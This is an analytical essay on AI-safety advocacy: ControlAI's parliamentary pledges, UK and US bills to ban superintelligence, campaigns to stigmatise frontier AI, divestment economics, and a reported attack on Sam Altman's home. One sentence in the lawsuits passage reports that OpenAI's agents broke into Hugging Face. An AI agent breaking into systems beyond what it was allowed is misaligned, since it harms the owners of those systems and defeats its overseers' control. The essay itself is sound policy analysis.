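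The request was even easier for Labour MPs to accept, because their party's 2024 manifesto had pledged binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI signatory, complained in December 2025 that the government had yet to introduce a bill, in a LabourList article that the blog plawiuk (2025) reposted. Signing may still have annoyed ministers who did not want to be reminded of the pledge, but an MP was unlikely to get into much trouble for quoting the manifesto.

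Public pledges vary widely in what they cost a politician.

| Commitment | What she gives up | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a risk | Very little, since famous scientists have already described it | The opening of ControlAI's statement |
| Backing regulation in general | Some goodwill from the industry, though she can still reject any particular bill | The end of ControlAI's statement |
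| Cosponsoring a bill or amendment | Room to object to the details, and perhaps her leaders' favour | The MPs behind Sobel's amendment |
| Promising a vote | The freedom to trade that vote or to follow her party | No prominent example by the 2026 midterms |

ControlAI's early success has therefore been in securing the two kinds of commitment that require the least from lawmakers. That is a sensible place to begin with people who had never heard of the subject, and a campaigner can ask them for more later.

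### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatories is a good result, lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen to vary in method, size and political setting. They recorded how many people each campaign recruited, how long this took and how many staff it had, and rated how much it asked of politicians and how new its issue was. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign, and that giving it more funding would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

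Several of these campaigns are poor comparisons for ControlAI's. Greenpeace collected its 223,737 pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign in two months. The Conservative Environment Network and the anti-poverty charity Results UK built groups for politicians to join. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures as well as MPs. Some of the other totals include only MPs, and the ranking changes when only MPs are counted for every campaign.

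| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | A statement calling for binding regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | A particular bill on climate and nature |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | A referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | A motion for a climate law |

On this measure ControlAI only matches Zero Hour, which asked for more, and is well behind the other two. The paper rated both groups' requests as "high" in cost, which seems too generous to ControlAI, whose statement names no bill.

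The paper's best argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the British public already wanted a referendum on the EU, and Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour existed. The campaigns in the comparison were also well known and fairly successful, which sets a high standard for ControlAI. Its record is good for a small team with an unfamiliar subject, though not clearly exceptional.

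Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and the government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the launch. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, was also competing with Labour for green voters. ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000, about a quarter of it in Britain, and those subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May. ControlAI needed fewer resources to get signatures than Friends of the Earth did, but it had not matched the pressure that the letters put on the government.

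Coalitions of politicians can also shrink quickly. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has some protection because its supporters come from several parties, but some of its 32 signatories in the Scottish and Welsh legislatures may have lost their seats in elections held two days after the May count of signatories.

### Why a pledge might bind

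Even a small commitment could lead to a larger one if people like to act consistently. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. Without an earlier request, 17% agreed, but nearly half agreed if someone had first asked them to sign a petition. Later studies have usually found much smaller effects. Politicians also have advisers and party managers who will point out the difference between signing a statement and voting for a bill.

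A lawmaker's signature can also make it politically safer for colleagues to state their support, as a respected outsider's endorsement does. This works even if the first signatories do nothing more, so a list of names may help a campaign more than the signatories' individual commitment would suggest.

A pledge can also bind politicians because they fear that voters will punish them for breaking it. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested this with survey experiments about American politicians and taxes in *Political Pledges as Credible Commitments* (2012). Voters thought a candidate who had signed a pledge was more firmly committed than one who had only stated the same position, and they reacted more harshly if the signer broke the commitment. The effect is probably smaller in a real election, because people judge the invented politicians in an experiment more easily than real ones,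 whom they may like for other reasons.

The most successful pledge of this kind is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which the American activist Grover Norquist began promoting in 1986. Signatories promise to oppose any net increase in income taxes. By 2011, 238 of the 242 Republicans in the House of Representatives and 41 of the 47 in the Senate had signed. President George H. W. Bush, who had promised not to raise taxes, agreed to a tax rise in 1990 and lost the 1992 election. For the next two decades, hardly any Republican in Congress voted to raise income taxes.

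Most of those Republicans disliked taxes anyway, so the pledge can't fully explain their opposition to tax increases. But it has features that ControlAI's statement lacks: it commits signatories to voting a particular way, a broken promise shows up in the voting record, and Norquist's organisation tells conservative primary voters who broke it. Norquist also decides what counts as a breach. On 1 January 2013, 85 House Republicans voted for a deal that left tax rates higher for top earners. Norquist ruled that they had kept the pledge, because the old lower rates had expired at midnight and the deal technically cut taxes for everyone else.

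British politicians have also signed a pledge to vote a particular way. Before the 2010 election, every Liberal Democrat who went on to become an MP signed a National Union of Students pledge to vote against any rise in university tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition government, and that December 21 of its 57 MPs voted against nearly tripling the maximum fee. About half voted for it, and the measure passed by 21 votes. At the 2015 election the party kept only eight seats. Voters had other reasons to abandon it, but few British politicians have forgotten the episode. The losses came too late to help the students, and politicians may have learned to avoid such pledges more than to keep them.

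Neither kind of punishment threatens ControlAI's signatories much. Half of those in Westminster are peers, who don't stand for election. An MP who signed can vote against every AI bill and say that each was the wrong form of regulation.

Parties keep more of their promises than most people think. For *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson and colleagues studied over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties were much more likely to see their pledges carried out if they entered government, and most likely if they governed alone. The study covered party pledges, so it doesn't show whether individual lawmakers keep theirs. But it does suggest that getting a policy into the governing party's manifesto is worth far more than getting backbenchers to sign a statement.

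Labour's promise on AI shows that even this can fail. Labour governs alone with a large majority, the best conditions in the study. In a Commons debate in December 2025, an MP said it was "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill that session, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister in the Lords, asked about AI legislation in July 2026, pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth.

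### Who signs and who decides

Ministers have to support government policy in public, so they can't sign a statement that presses the government to act. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament are therefore backbenchers, opposition politicians and peers. Some used to hold high office, including Viscount Camrose, minister for AI in the last Conservative government, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. These supporters can advise and embarrass ministers, but a government with a large majority does not need their votes.

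AI companies focus on the ministers who make decisions. Using official disclosures, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the department in charge of AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers are supposed to meet the industries they oversee, and the count excludes ControlAI's briefing of officials. But if ministers hear mostly from companies, persuading half of the backbenchers in meetings may not change what the government does.

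An easy signature could even make a lawmaker less likely to take harder action. In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that American legislators can gain as much from taking a popular position as from getting anything done about it, since voters rarely know who caused a result. A lawmaker who has signed ControlAI's statement can tell worried constituents that she has acted. Experiments with the general public suggest a similar effect. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) found that people who gave a cause token support in public, for example by wearing a badge, were usually no more willing to help it afterwards than people who had done nothing. Those who gave token support in private were more willing. The researchers thought public support had already satisfied people's wish to look good.

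ControlAI goes back to supporters and asks them to speak in a debate or sign an amendment, which is a reasonable way to keep their support from ending with a signature. If all 11 co-sponsors of the amendment had signed the statement, about a quarter of the MPs on the list went on to co-sponsor it. The proportion is hard to interpret without knowing how many MPs ControlAI asked, but it suggests that far fewer make the third kind of commitment than the second.

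### The British amendment and bill

Sobel tabled the amendment, known as NC12, on 18 March 2026, and ControlAI helped draft it. NC12 would have amended a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks, allowing the government to give the technology secretary "last-resort powers" over AI. In an emergency that threatened catastrophic harm, the secretary could order the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to hold regular drills, and the government would publish a report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence.

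NC12 was a much smaller step than a ban. It dealt with AI that was already doing damage and did not limit what companies could train. It also only allowed the government to create the powers through later regulations. Its limited scope helped it attract MPs as far apart as John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June with about 20 other proposed clauses (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill had reached a Lords committee by August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). In September the government was still only "exploring" narrow measures against AI's threats to national security, so ministers probably did not accept the powers.

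Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would ban the development of AI that could make human authorities ineffective and so seriously damage national security. It would also control the work that leads to such systems, create new crimes punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban.

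ControlAI's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law, because the government controls nearly all of Parliament's time. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support this one. Parliament did suspend the death penalty for murder in 1965 and legalise abortion in 1967 through private members' bills, but the government made time for both. ControlAI's bill also needs government time, and a few more signatures from backbenchers are unlikely to secure it.

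The bill still helps the campaign, because ControlAI can now ask lawmakers whether they support a particular law, and a "yes" would mean much more than a signature on the earlier statement. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined the coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, and he went on to lead on both the amendment and the bill. One committed MP can do more for a campaign than dozens of passive supporters, but Sobel may have been ready to act before anyone asked him to sign.

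### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced legislation for a US ban the same month, on 3 September. This made him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but that statement doesn't establish how much ControlAI influenced the American bill.

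The act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. The act would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

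In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. This threshold is lower than ControlAI's, and AI companies could argue that it covers products already on sale. A lawmaker who agrees that nobody should build an uncontrollable machine might therefore hesitate to vote for a law that could take away a tool her constituents use at work.

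The bill's prospects in the current Congress are poor. Republicans control both chambers, President Trump wants to win the race to superintelligence, and any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI safety, called for "a more measured approach", while praising Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously. The Democrats' gains in November will help if the sponsors try again, but Sanders and Casar come from the left of American politics and will need to win supporters outside it.

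Cosponsoring a bill would be a better sign of a lawmaker's support than signing a statement. In *Commitment and Consequences* (2013), William Bernhard and Tracy Sulkin found that members of the House seldom vote against bills they have cosponsored, and that those who do later have more trouble finding cosponsors for their own bills. Colleagues can punish a broken commitment even if voters never hear of it. But most bills never reach a vote, so a member can often cosponsor one without expecting to have to vote for it.

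Promises to vote for a ban were not prominent in the 2026 midterm campaign, if anyone asked candidates to make them. Six weeks before the election, Sanders said of the issue, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Candidates talked far more about data centres and electricity bills. An equivalent of Norquist's pledge would also need a group with enough voters behind it to punish a broken promise, and the AI campaigns had no such group.

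Rep. Ted Lieu signed a statement on extinction before ControlAI began. He has since introduced a bill with a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, that would let the Department of Homeland Security restrict a dangerous AI system or shut it down. Lieu's office listed ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's supporters. Like NC12, the bill stops well short of a ban. It has support from both parties, which Sanders and Casar still need.

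## Stigmatising frontier AI development

Some campaigners hope to stigmatise frontier AI development by making it so morally disreputable that people leave the field, investors withdraw and the public stops tolerating it. They want a form of pressure that doesn't depend on a vote, because a ban on superintelligence needs a legislative majority and no campaign has come close to winning one.

### The case for disgrace

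Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, set out the theory in May 2023. He thought an angry public could cut off the talent and money that AGI forecasters, who usually focused on how hard AGI would be to build, assumed would keep arriving. He expected people to turn against AI over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence. In his account, disgust then spreads by association. Engineers leave a career that embarrasses their families, investors worry about their reputations, and banks, landlords and law firms refuse the companies' business. Governments can easily ban what most people already consider evil, and citizens help enforce the ban by reporting violators.

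Miller first forecast this backlash without saying whether it would be good, but he later recommended it. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, he argues that anyone who calls AI a threat to everyone's children but won't condemn the people building it won't seem to believe the warning. He also thinks disgrace can work faster than law because campaigners don't have to wait for an election or a treaty. In his view, they can take away the admiration that comes with a developer's job, even though they can't take away the salary or shares.

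In September 2025 Miller made the argument at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including staff from the Trump administration. According to The Verge, excerpted in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, he called for a "literal holy war" against AI developers, whom he described as "betrayers of our species". He later posted the speech as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. One reader, Kaj Sotala, had expected to like a talk that explained AI risk in terms conservatives care about, but thought much of it demonised developers instead of looking for common ground. An appeal aimed at one side of politics also risks creating a stigma that only half the country accepts, which developers could bear much more easily.

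Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes a more modest version of the case. In early 2024, in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she described OpenAI's staff as having interesting work, a great deal of money and a public that considered them heroes. She knew some who would never have taken the job if it had carried a stigma. She thought protests could take away the hero status, which might change the minds of people who were already unsure. Her language has since become harsher. In a post on what she calls callouts, Elmore (2026) wrote that hesitating to correct the people building dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". She told Shapira that the staff should think of the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies convicted Nazi leaders of crimes that no law had defined when they committed them.

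Stigma could slow AI development by driving away talent or capital. It could also do so by taking away the industry's social licence, the public tolerance it needs to operate in addition to legal permits.

### Talent

People care about the moral reputation of their work. In the 1990s the economist Robert Frank asked graduating students at Cornell whether they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes. Nearly nine in ten preferred the charity at equal pay, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to work for Camel. The question was hypothetical, and graduates with debts might accept less in practice.

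Social pressure can also encourage AI development, according to a former OpenAI employee. Replying to a post in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, this person wrote that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might kill everyone. The person added that status and peer pressure had strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected". If people join the industry because it is esteemed, some should leave when it no longer is.

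But the companies can afford to pay researchers more to offset the stigma. If a developer employs 2,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, and stigma forces it to pay them 50% more, the extra cost is $1 billion a year. Anthropic raised more than 80 times that when it sold shares in November 2026. It would hurt a company more if a few exceptional researchers refused to work there at any salary, though a company needs fewer people as its models take over more of the research.

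The oil industry has faced similar stigma. The number of American undergraduates studying petroleum engineering fell by about three quarters in the decade after 2014. Climate change probably put some students off, but the price of oil had also crashed and companies had laid off thousands of engineers. American oil production still reached a record in 2023. Miller believes stigma crushed behaviour genetics and intelligence research, but that is hard to reconcile with a 2022 study of the genetics of educational attainment that used data from about 3 million people. He is more convincing when he says that researchers in those fields have learned to withstand criticism, and that AI researchers have had little practice at it.

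Condemnation also has to come from someone whose opinion matters to the person condemned. Elmore's interviewer at The Inside View doubted that a small crowd outside OpenAI could compete with the millions of people online who had supported Sam Altman when the board dismissed him. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied to Miller's plea that he was one of its intended targets and doubted it would work. He compared it to the tactics of the animal rights group PETA, which he also thought weren't very effective. A target has an obvious interest in calling such tactics ineffective, but his reply is consistent with the interviewer's worry that protests would mostly make staff angry.

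There seems to be no public data on how many people refuse jobs at frontier AI companies for moral reasons. Elmore has moved much of her effort elsewhere. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she gave up on people who depend on the industry's money and glory, and turned to what she called the "moral majority". A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 replied that giving up on people like them was a mistake. By mid-2026, Elmore told Shapira that PauseAI US was focusing less on protests at company offices.

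### Capital

Students and churches have often asked investors to divest from companies they consider immoral, which means selling their shares. Divestment usually has little effect on a company's finances because someone else buys the shares. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) explains how it could work in theory. Sellers have to accept a lower price to attract buyers, so the company gives up more of its future profits for each dollar it raises. Its cost of capital therefore rises, and some projects stop being worthwhile. Divestment slows a company down only if this rise is large enough to change its plans.

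If 100 equally rich investors each held 1% of an AI company and two sold in protest, the other 98 would each need to increase their holding by only about 2%. The shares behave much like others they could own, so a tiny discount would persuade them to buy. The company would also lose the two shareholders most likely to vote for caution.

Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 presentation of *The Impact of Impact Investing* gives an approximate formula:

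rise in cost of capital ≈ *P* × *V* × *g* / (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*²)

Here *P* is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets, *V* is the shunned companies' share of the stock market, and *g* is the share of investors' money that refuses to own them. The correlation *r* measures how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market. At a correlation of 1 they would be perfect substitutes, and divestment would have no effect. Berk and van Binsbergen's figures for American ethical investment give

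0.06 × 0.27 × 0.02 / 0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000045,

or 0.0045%. The next table applies the formula to a company financing a $10 billion data centre, from which its investors might want $1 billion a year.

| Share of money that refuses | Rise in cost of capital | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0045% | $450,000 |
| 33% | 0.11% | $11 million |
| 50% | 0.22% | $22 million |
| 80% | 0.88% | $88 million |

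Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that a significant effect would require investors holding more than 80% of the market to take part. AI companies might differ from the companies in their data, but not by enough to make the strategy work. If AI companies made up 10% of the market and had a correlation with it of only 0.5, a boycott by investors holding 2% of the money would raise the AI companies' cost of capital by about 0.009%.

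Some studies of actual returns find larger effects. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites research in which companies with markedly worse environmental and social ratings had expected returns 0.13% a month higher, or about 1.6% a year. Investors may want that premium because they dislike the companies, or because such companies are more likely to face lawsuits and new regulations. If legal risk is the reason, stigma would raise a company's costs mainly by making people expect new regulations.

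A private company with only a few large backers is more vulnerable to losing one than a public company is, because each is hard to replace. Frontier AI companies were in this position for years, with OpenAI depending heavily on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Selling shares to the public gives a company access to nearly every investor in the world, so the best time to discourage Anthropic's backers has probably passed.

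A campaign that began in 1999 nearly cut off financial services to Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British animal-testing company. Activists harassed the company and its banks, insurers and shareholders, and some attacked people and property. By 2001 no commercial bank would take its account, so the Bank of England provided one. The British government also arranged insurance, and courts later sent the campaign's leaders to prison. A government that considers AI essential to national security would probably help an AI company in the same way.

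### What the Oxford study found

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) argues that divestment takes little money from its targets. The Oxford researchers estimated that the world's university endowments and public pension funds held $240 billion to $600 billion of oil and gas shares, and expected indifferent investors to buy whatever these endowments and funds sold. After three decades of campaigning against tobacco, only about 80 organisations had substantially divested, out of more than 1,000 that might have.

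Ansar and colleagues thought the public shaming that comes with divestment threatened fossil fuel companies far more than the sales themselves. Suppliers, job applicants and politicians avoid a company with a bad reputation. In almost every case they reviewed, from tobacco to apartheid South Africa, campaigners also successfully lobbied for laws restricting the companies. Once investors expect such a law, even those with no moral objection value the companies less.

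Public anger may have caused both the divestment and the laws, so the laws might have passed without the divestment. Later evidence for the theory is mixed. More than 1,600 institutions have pledged to divest from at least some fossil fuels, but the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024. According to a University of Cambridge report, critics call divestment a "hollow gesture", while supporters credit it with reviving the environmental movement among young people. Ansar and colleagues themselves expected fossil fuel companies to survive the stigma.

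Their findings also weaken the claim that stigma works faster than law. If stigma works mainly by making restrictive laws easier to pass, campaigners still have to wait for those laws.

### What earlier taboos had in common

Miller cites the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning as cases where moral revulsion prepared the way for law. Landmines and tobacco are two other examples.

| Target | What helped campaigners | Result |
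|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | The horror of gas in the First World War, and doubts about its military value | Treaties against use (1925) and possession (1993); Iraq and Syria later used them |
| Landmines | Maimed civilians, and armies that could manage without them | A treaty within five years of the campaign's launch; the United States, Russia and China never joined |
| Human cloning | Widespread disgust, and almost nobody who stood to profit | Bans in dozens of countries; no confirmed case |
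| Tobacco | Proof of harm to smokers and bystanders, followed by taxes and smoking bans | Smoking among American adults fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11%; over a billion people worldwide still use tobacco |

Stigma worked most quickly or completely against gas, landmines and human cloning, and the people who had to give these up didn't value them very much. Most generals could fight without gas or landmines, and few people wanted to clone a human. A taboo can weaken when keeping it requires a greater sacrifice. Five NATO members that border Russia began leaving the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared an invasion.

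Cloning is the most encouraging precedent for AI campaigners because the research itself became stigmatised before anyone had a product to sell. The reaction was similar in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Frontier AI differs because it already earns billions of dollars and governments believe it will decide which country is the most powerful.

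Tobacco shows that a rich industry with a popular product can be stigmatised. But scientists could count the deaths from smoking, and the decline in American smoking took more than half a century, which is too long for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

### A product with a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them would probably resent being told they were taking part in something evil. Campaigners therefore need to stigmatise the development of stronger systems, not the use of existing ones. Miller tries to do this. He says he does not object to self-driving cars or other AI built for one purpose, and he is chief science adviser to a company that uses AI to match couples for marriage.

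People can condemn how a product is made while continuing to buy it. In 2018, 63% of California's voters supported a ban on selling eggs and certain meats from animals kept in cramped cages, though most of them presumably ate eggs and meat. The European Union has banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals, and Europeans still wear make-up. Eggs, meat and cosmetics all stayed on sale under these bans, as today's AI models would under a pause. But it is harder to separate the product from its development with AI than with cosmetics, because the fees people pay for current models help to finance the next ones.

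Elmore calls another difficulty entanglement. In her 2024 interview, she predicted that people who found even minor uses for AI would warm to it and become less willing to limit it, particularly if it met an emotional need. She took this as a reason to seek a pause early. Her prediction hasn't clearly come true. AI use has grown greatly since then, but most American adults still want AI to develop more slowly.

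Willison (2026) quotes an AI industry leader who accepts that the public has a negative view of AI but blames a loss of trust in companies and governments that goes back decades. The leader denies that AI leaders' warnings are the main cause, as one would expect from someone who has issued such warnings. If old mistrust does explain most of the hostility, the campaigns can take advantage of hostility that they can't claim to have created.

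The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are the clearest sign that the industry's social licence is weakening. But most of those voters had local complaints, which a developer can often settle without giving up the work that Miller and Elmore condemn.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a group led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signed statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and uses its reputation for safety "to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Anthropic has long argued that if others will build powerful AI anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

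Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the signatories as a rare coalition. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. About 430 people had signed by the next evening (Frank, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

Anthropic sold its shares the day after the statement appeared. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

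Investors were willing to buy, as Berk and van Binsbergen's model would predict. The offering doesn't rule out an effect from the statement, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. If the statement lowered the offer price by 1%, Anthropic raised about $800 million less than it could have, but a change that small would be undetectable in a share price that moved this much. One day was also very little time for a stigma to form. Recruitment over the next few years would be a better test, although the offering complicates it by making the company's shares a more attractive form of pay.

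The statement may also be a poor test of stigma against frontier AI in general, because it singles out Anthropic, largely for hypocrisy. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and helped to start a movement for faster AI development. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants an international halt, signed too. The two can agree about Anthropic's conduct without agreeing that anyone should stop developing frontier AI. An engineer or customer persuaded by the statement could move to OpenAI or Google. Ansar and colleagues predicted a similar result for fossil fuels, with the stigma falling hardest on companies that said one thing and did another, and a few becoming scapegoats for the rest.

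That month also brought new lawsuits over the danger of losing control of AI. On 12 November, nonprofit organisations including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity, according to Claims Journal. Four days later, California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court order could stop a company even if public disgrace can't. But California was suing over an actual break-in, and would have had grounds to do so even if the public admired the industry.

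### Whether condemnation leads to violence

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building. Police reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

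The suspect had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages there explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Elmore, whose organisation runs a separate server, told Shapira that the suspect had received a warning over one message and had not finished the process of becoming a volunteer. The suspect had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting there after being told firmly that it would.

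All three groups condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* goes further and rejects personal attacks on people in the industry as unethical, whether or not they would help the cause. It promises respectful dialogue with everyone involved, including AI companies. This differs sharply from Miller's call to ostracise developers, although Miller also rules out violence.

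Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed the campaigns for years, blames their message. She told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicals after hearing repeatedly that extinction is near, even if nobody tells them to attack anyone. Transformer described how such a person might reason that if superintelligent AI will kill everyone, burning down one executive's house could seem the lesser evil. Even if that were true, the attack wouldn't stop AI development, because the company would carry on under someone else and its rivals would continue too.

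Some research supports part of Weiss-Blatt's concern. Marlon Mooijman and colleagues (2018) studied the 2015 Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a young black man, from injuries he suffered in police custody. There were more arrests during hours when tweets about the protests contained more moral language. In their experiments, people were more willing to accept violence at a protest if they saw the issue as a moral one and believed that others shared their view. A successful stigma would create both conditions, though accepting violence in an experiment is still very far from committing it.

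Even a tiny risk that any one person will turn violent matters when the audience is large. If campaigners and scientists convinced 50 million people that AI will probably kill everyone, and one in ten million of them turned violent, there would be five attackers. No group could find them all by vetting its volunteers. But the same calculation applies to anyone who gives the warning, including Altman, who has said that getting AI wrong could mean "lights out for all of us".

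Campaigners reply that a peaceful movement gives frightened people something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack had made nonviolent organising more important. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery. This argument is hard to test because nobody can count the attacks that a peaceful outlet prevents. Such an outlet doesn't work for everyone. Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence.

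Elmore received comments that frightened her after Weiss-Blatt linked PauseAI to the attack. She also argues that if warning about AI makes campaigners responsible for what a stranger does to Altman, then calling her a violent revolutionary makes Weiss-Blatt responsible for what a stranger might do to her. A rule against saying anything that might inspire an attacker would also silence the campaigns' critics.

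Campaigners who call named developers traitors to the human species give a violent person specific targets. They can avoid this by calling the race to superintelligence reckless instead. The taboo on human cloning took hold without a campaign of hatred against individual biologists, so a stigma on frontier AI may not need one either.

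## Attacking AI companies or winning over their employees

PauseAI and PauseAI US, which both condemn frontier AI development, took different positions on how to treat the people who do it. In 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders, though the two groups still shared a name. By early September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and many others in AI safety were arguing online about whether PauseAI was right to do so.

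PauseAI's announcement sets a rule of criticising harmful actions without attacking anyone's character. It argues that personal attacks conflict with the group's commitment to nonviolence, and that a movement cannot succeed "by vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table".

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US often breaks this rule. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought companies like it had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. *The moral critic of the AI industry* reports that Elmore responded "Sellout" and called his long explanation "grade A cope". PauseAI's rule would have allowed her to say he was wrong to take the job, but not that he had sold out.

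Elmore defends such callouts by saying that the world is in an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. She thinks an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that callouts bring in donors and volunteers. She also denies that a better tone would help. In her view, AI company staff dislike the criticism because they know they are doing something wrong.

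Many people who disliked Elmore's posts still thought the rule was a mistake. They pointed out that people judge character from actions and need to warn each other about anyone who breaks promises. One commenter argued by analogy that if a group's members exaggerated the dangers of AI, the group should tell them to be accurate, not forbid them to discuss the dangers. Another suggested that an organisation should state only what it can verify, such as that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last, and let members decide whether to trust him. This seems a better rule for a federation, because its volunteers are unlikely to agree about a stranger's motives.

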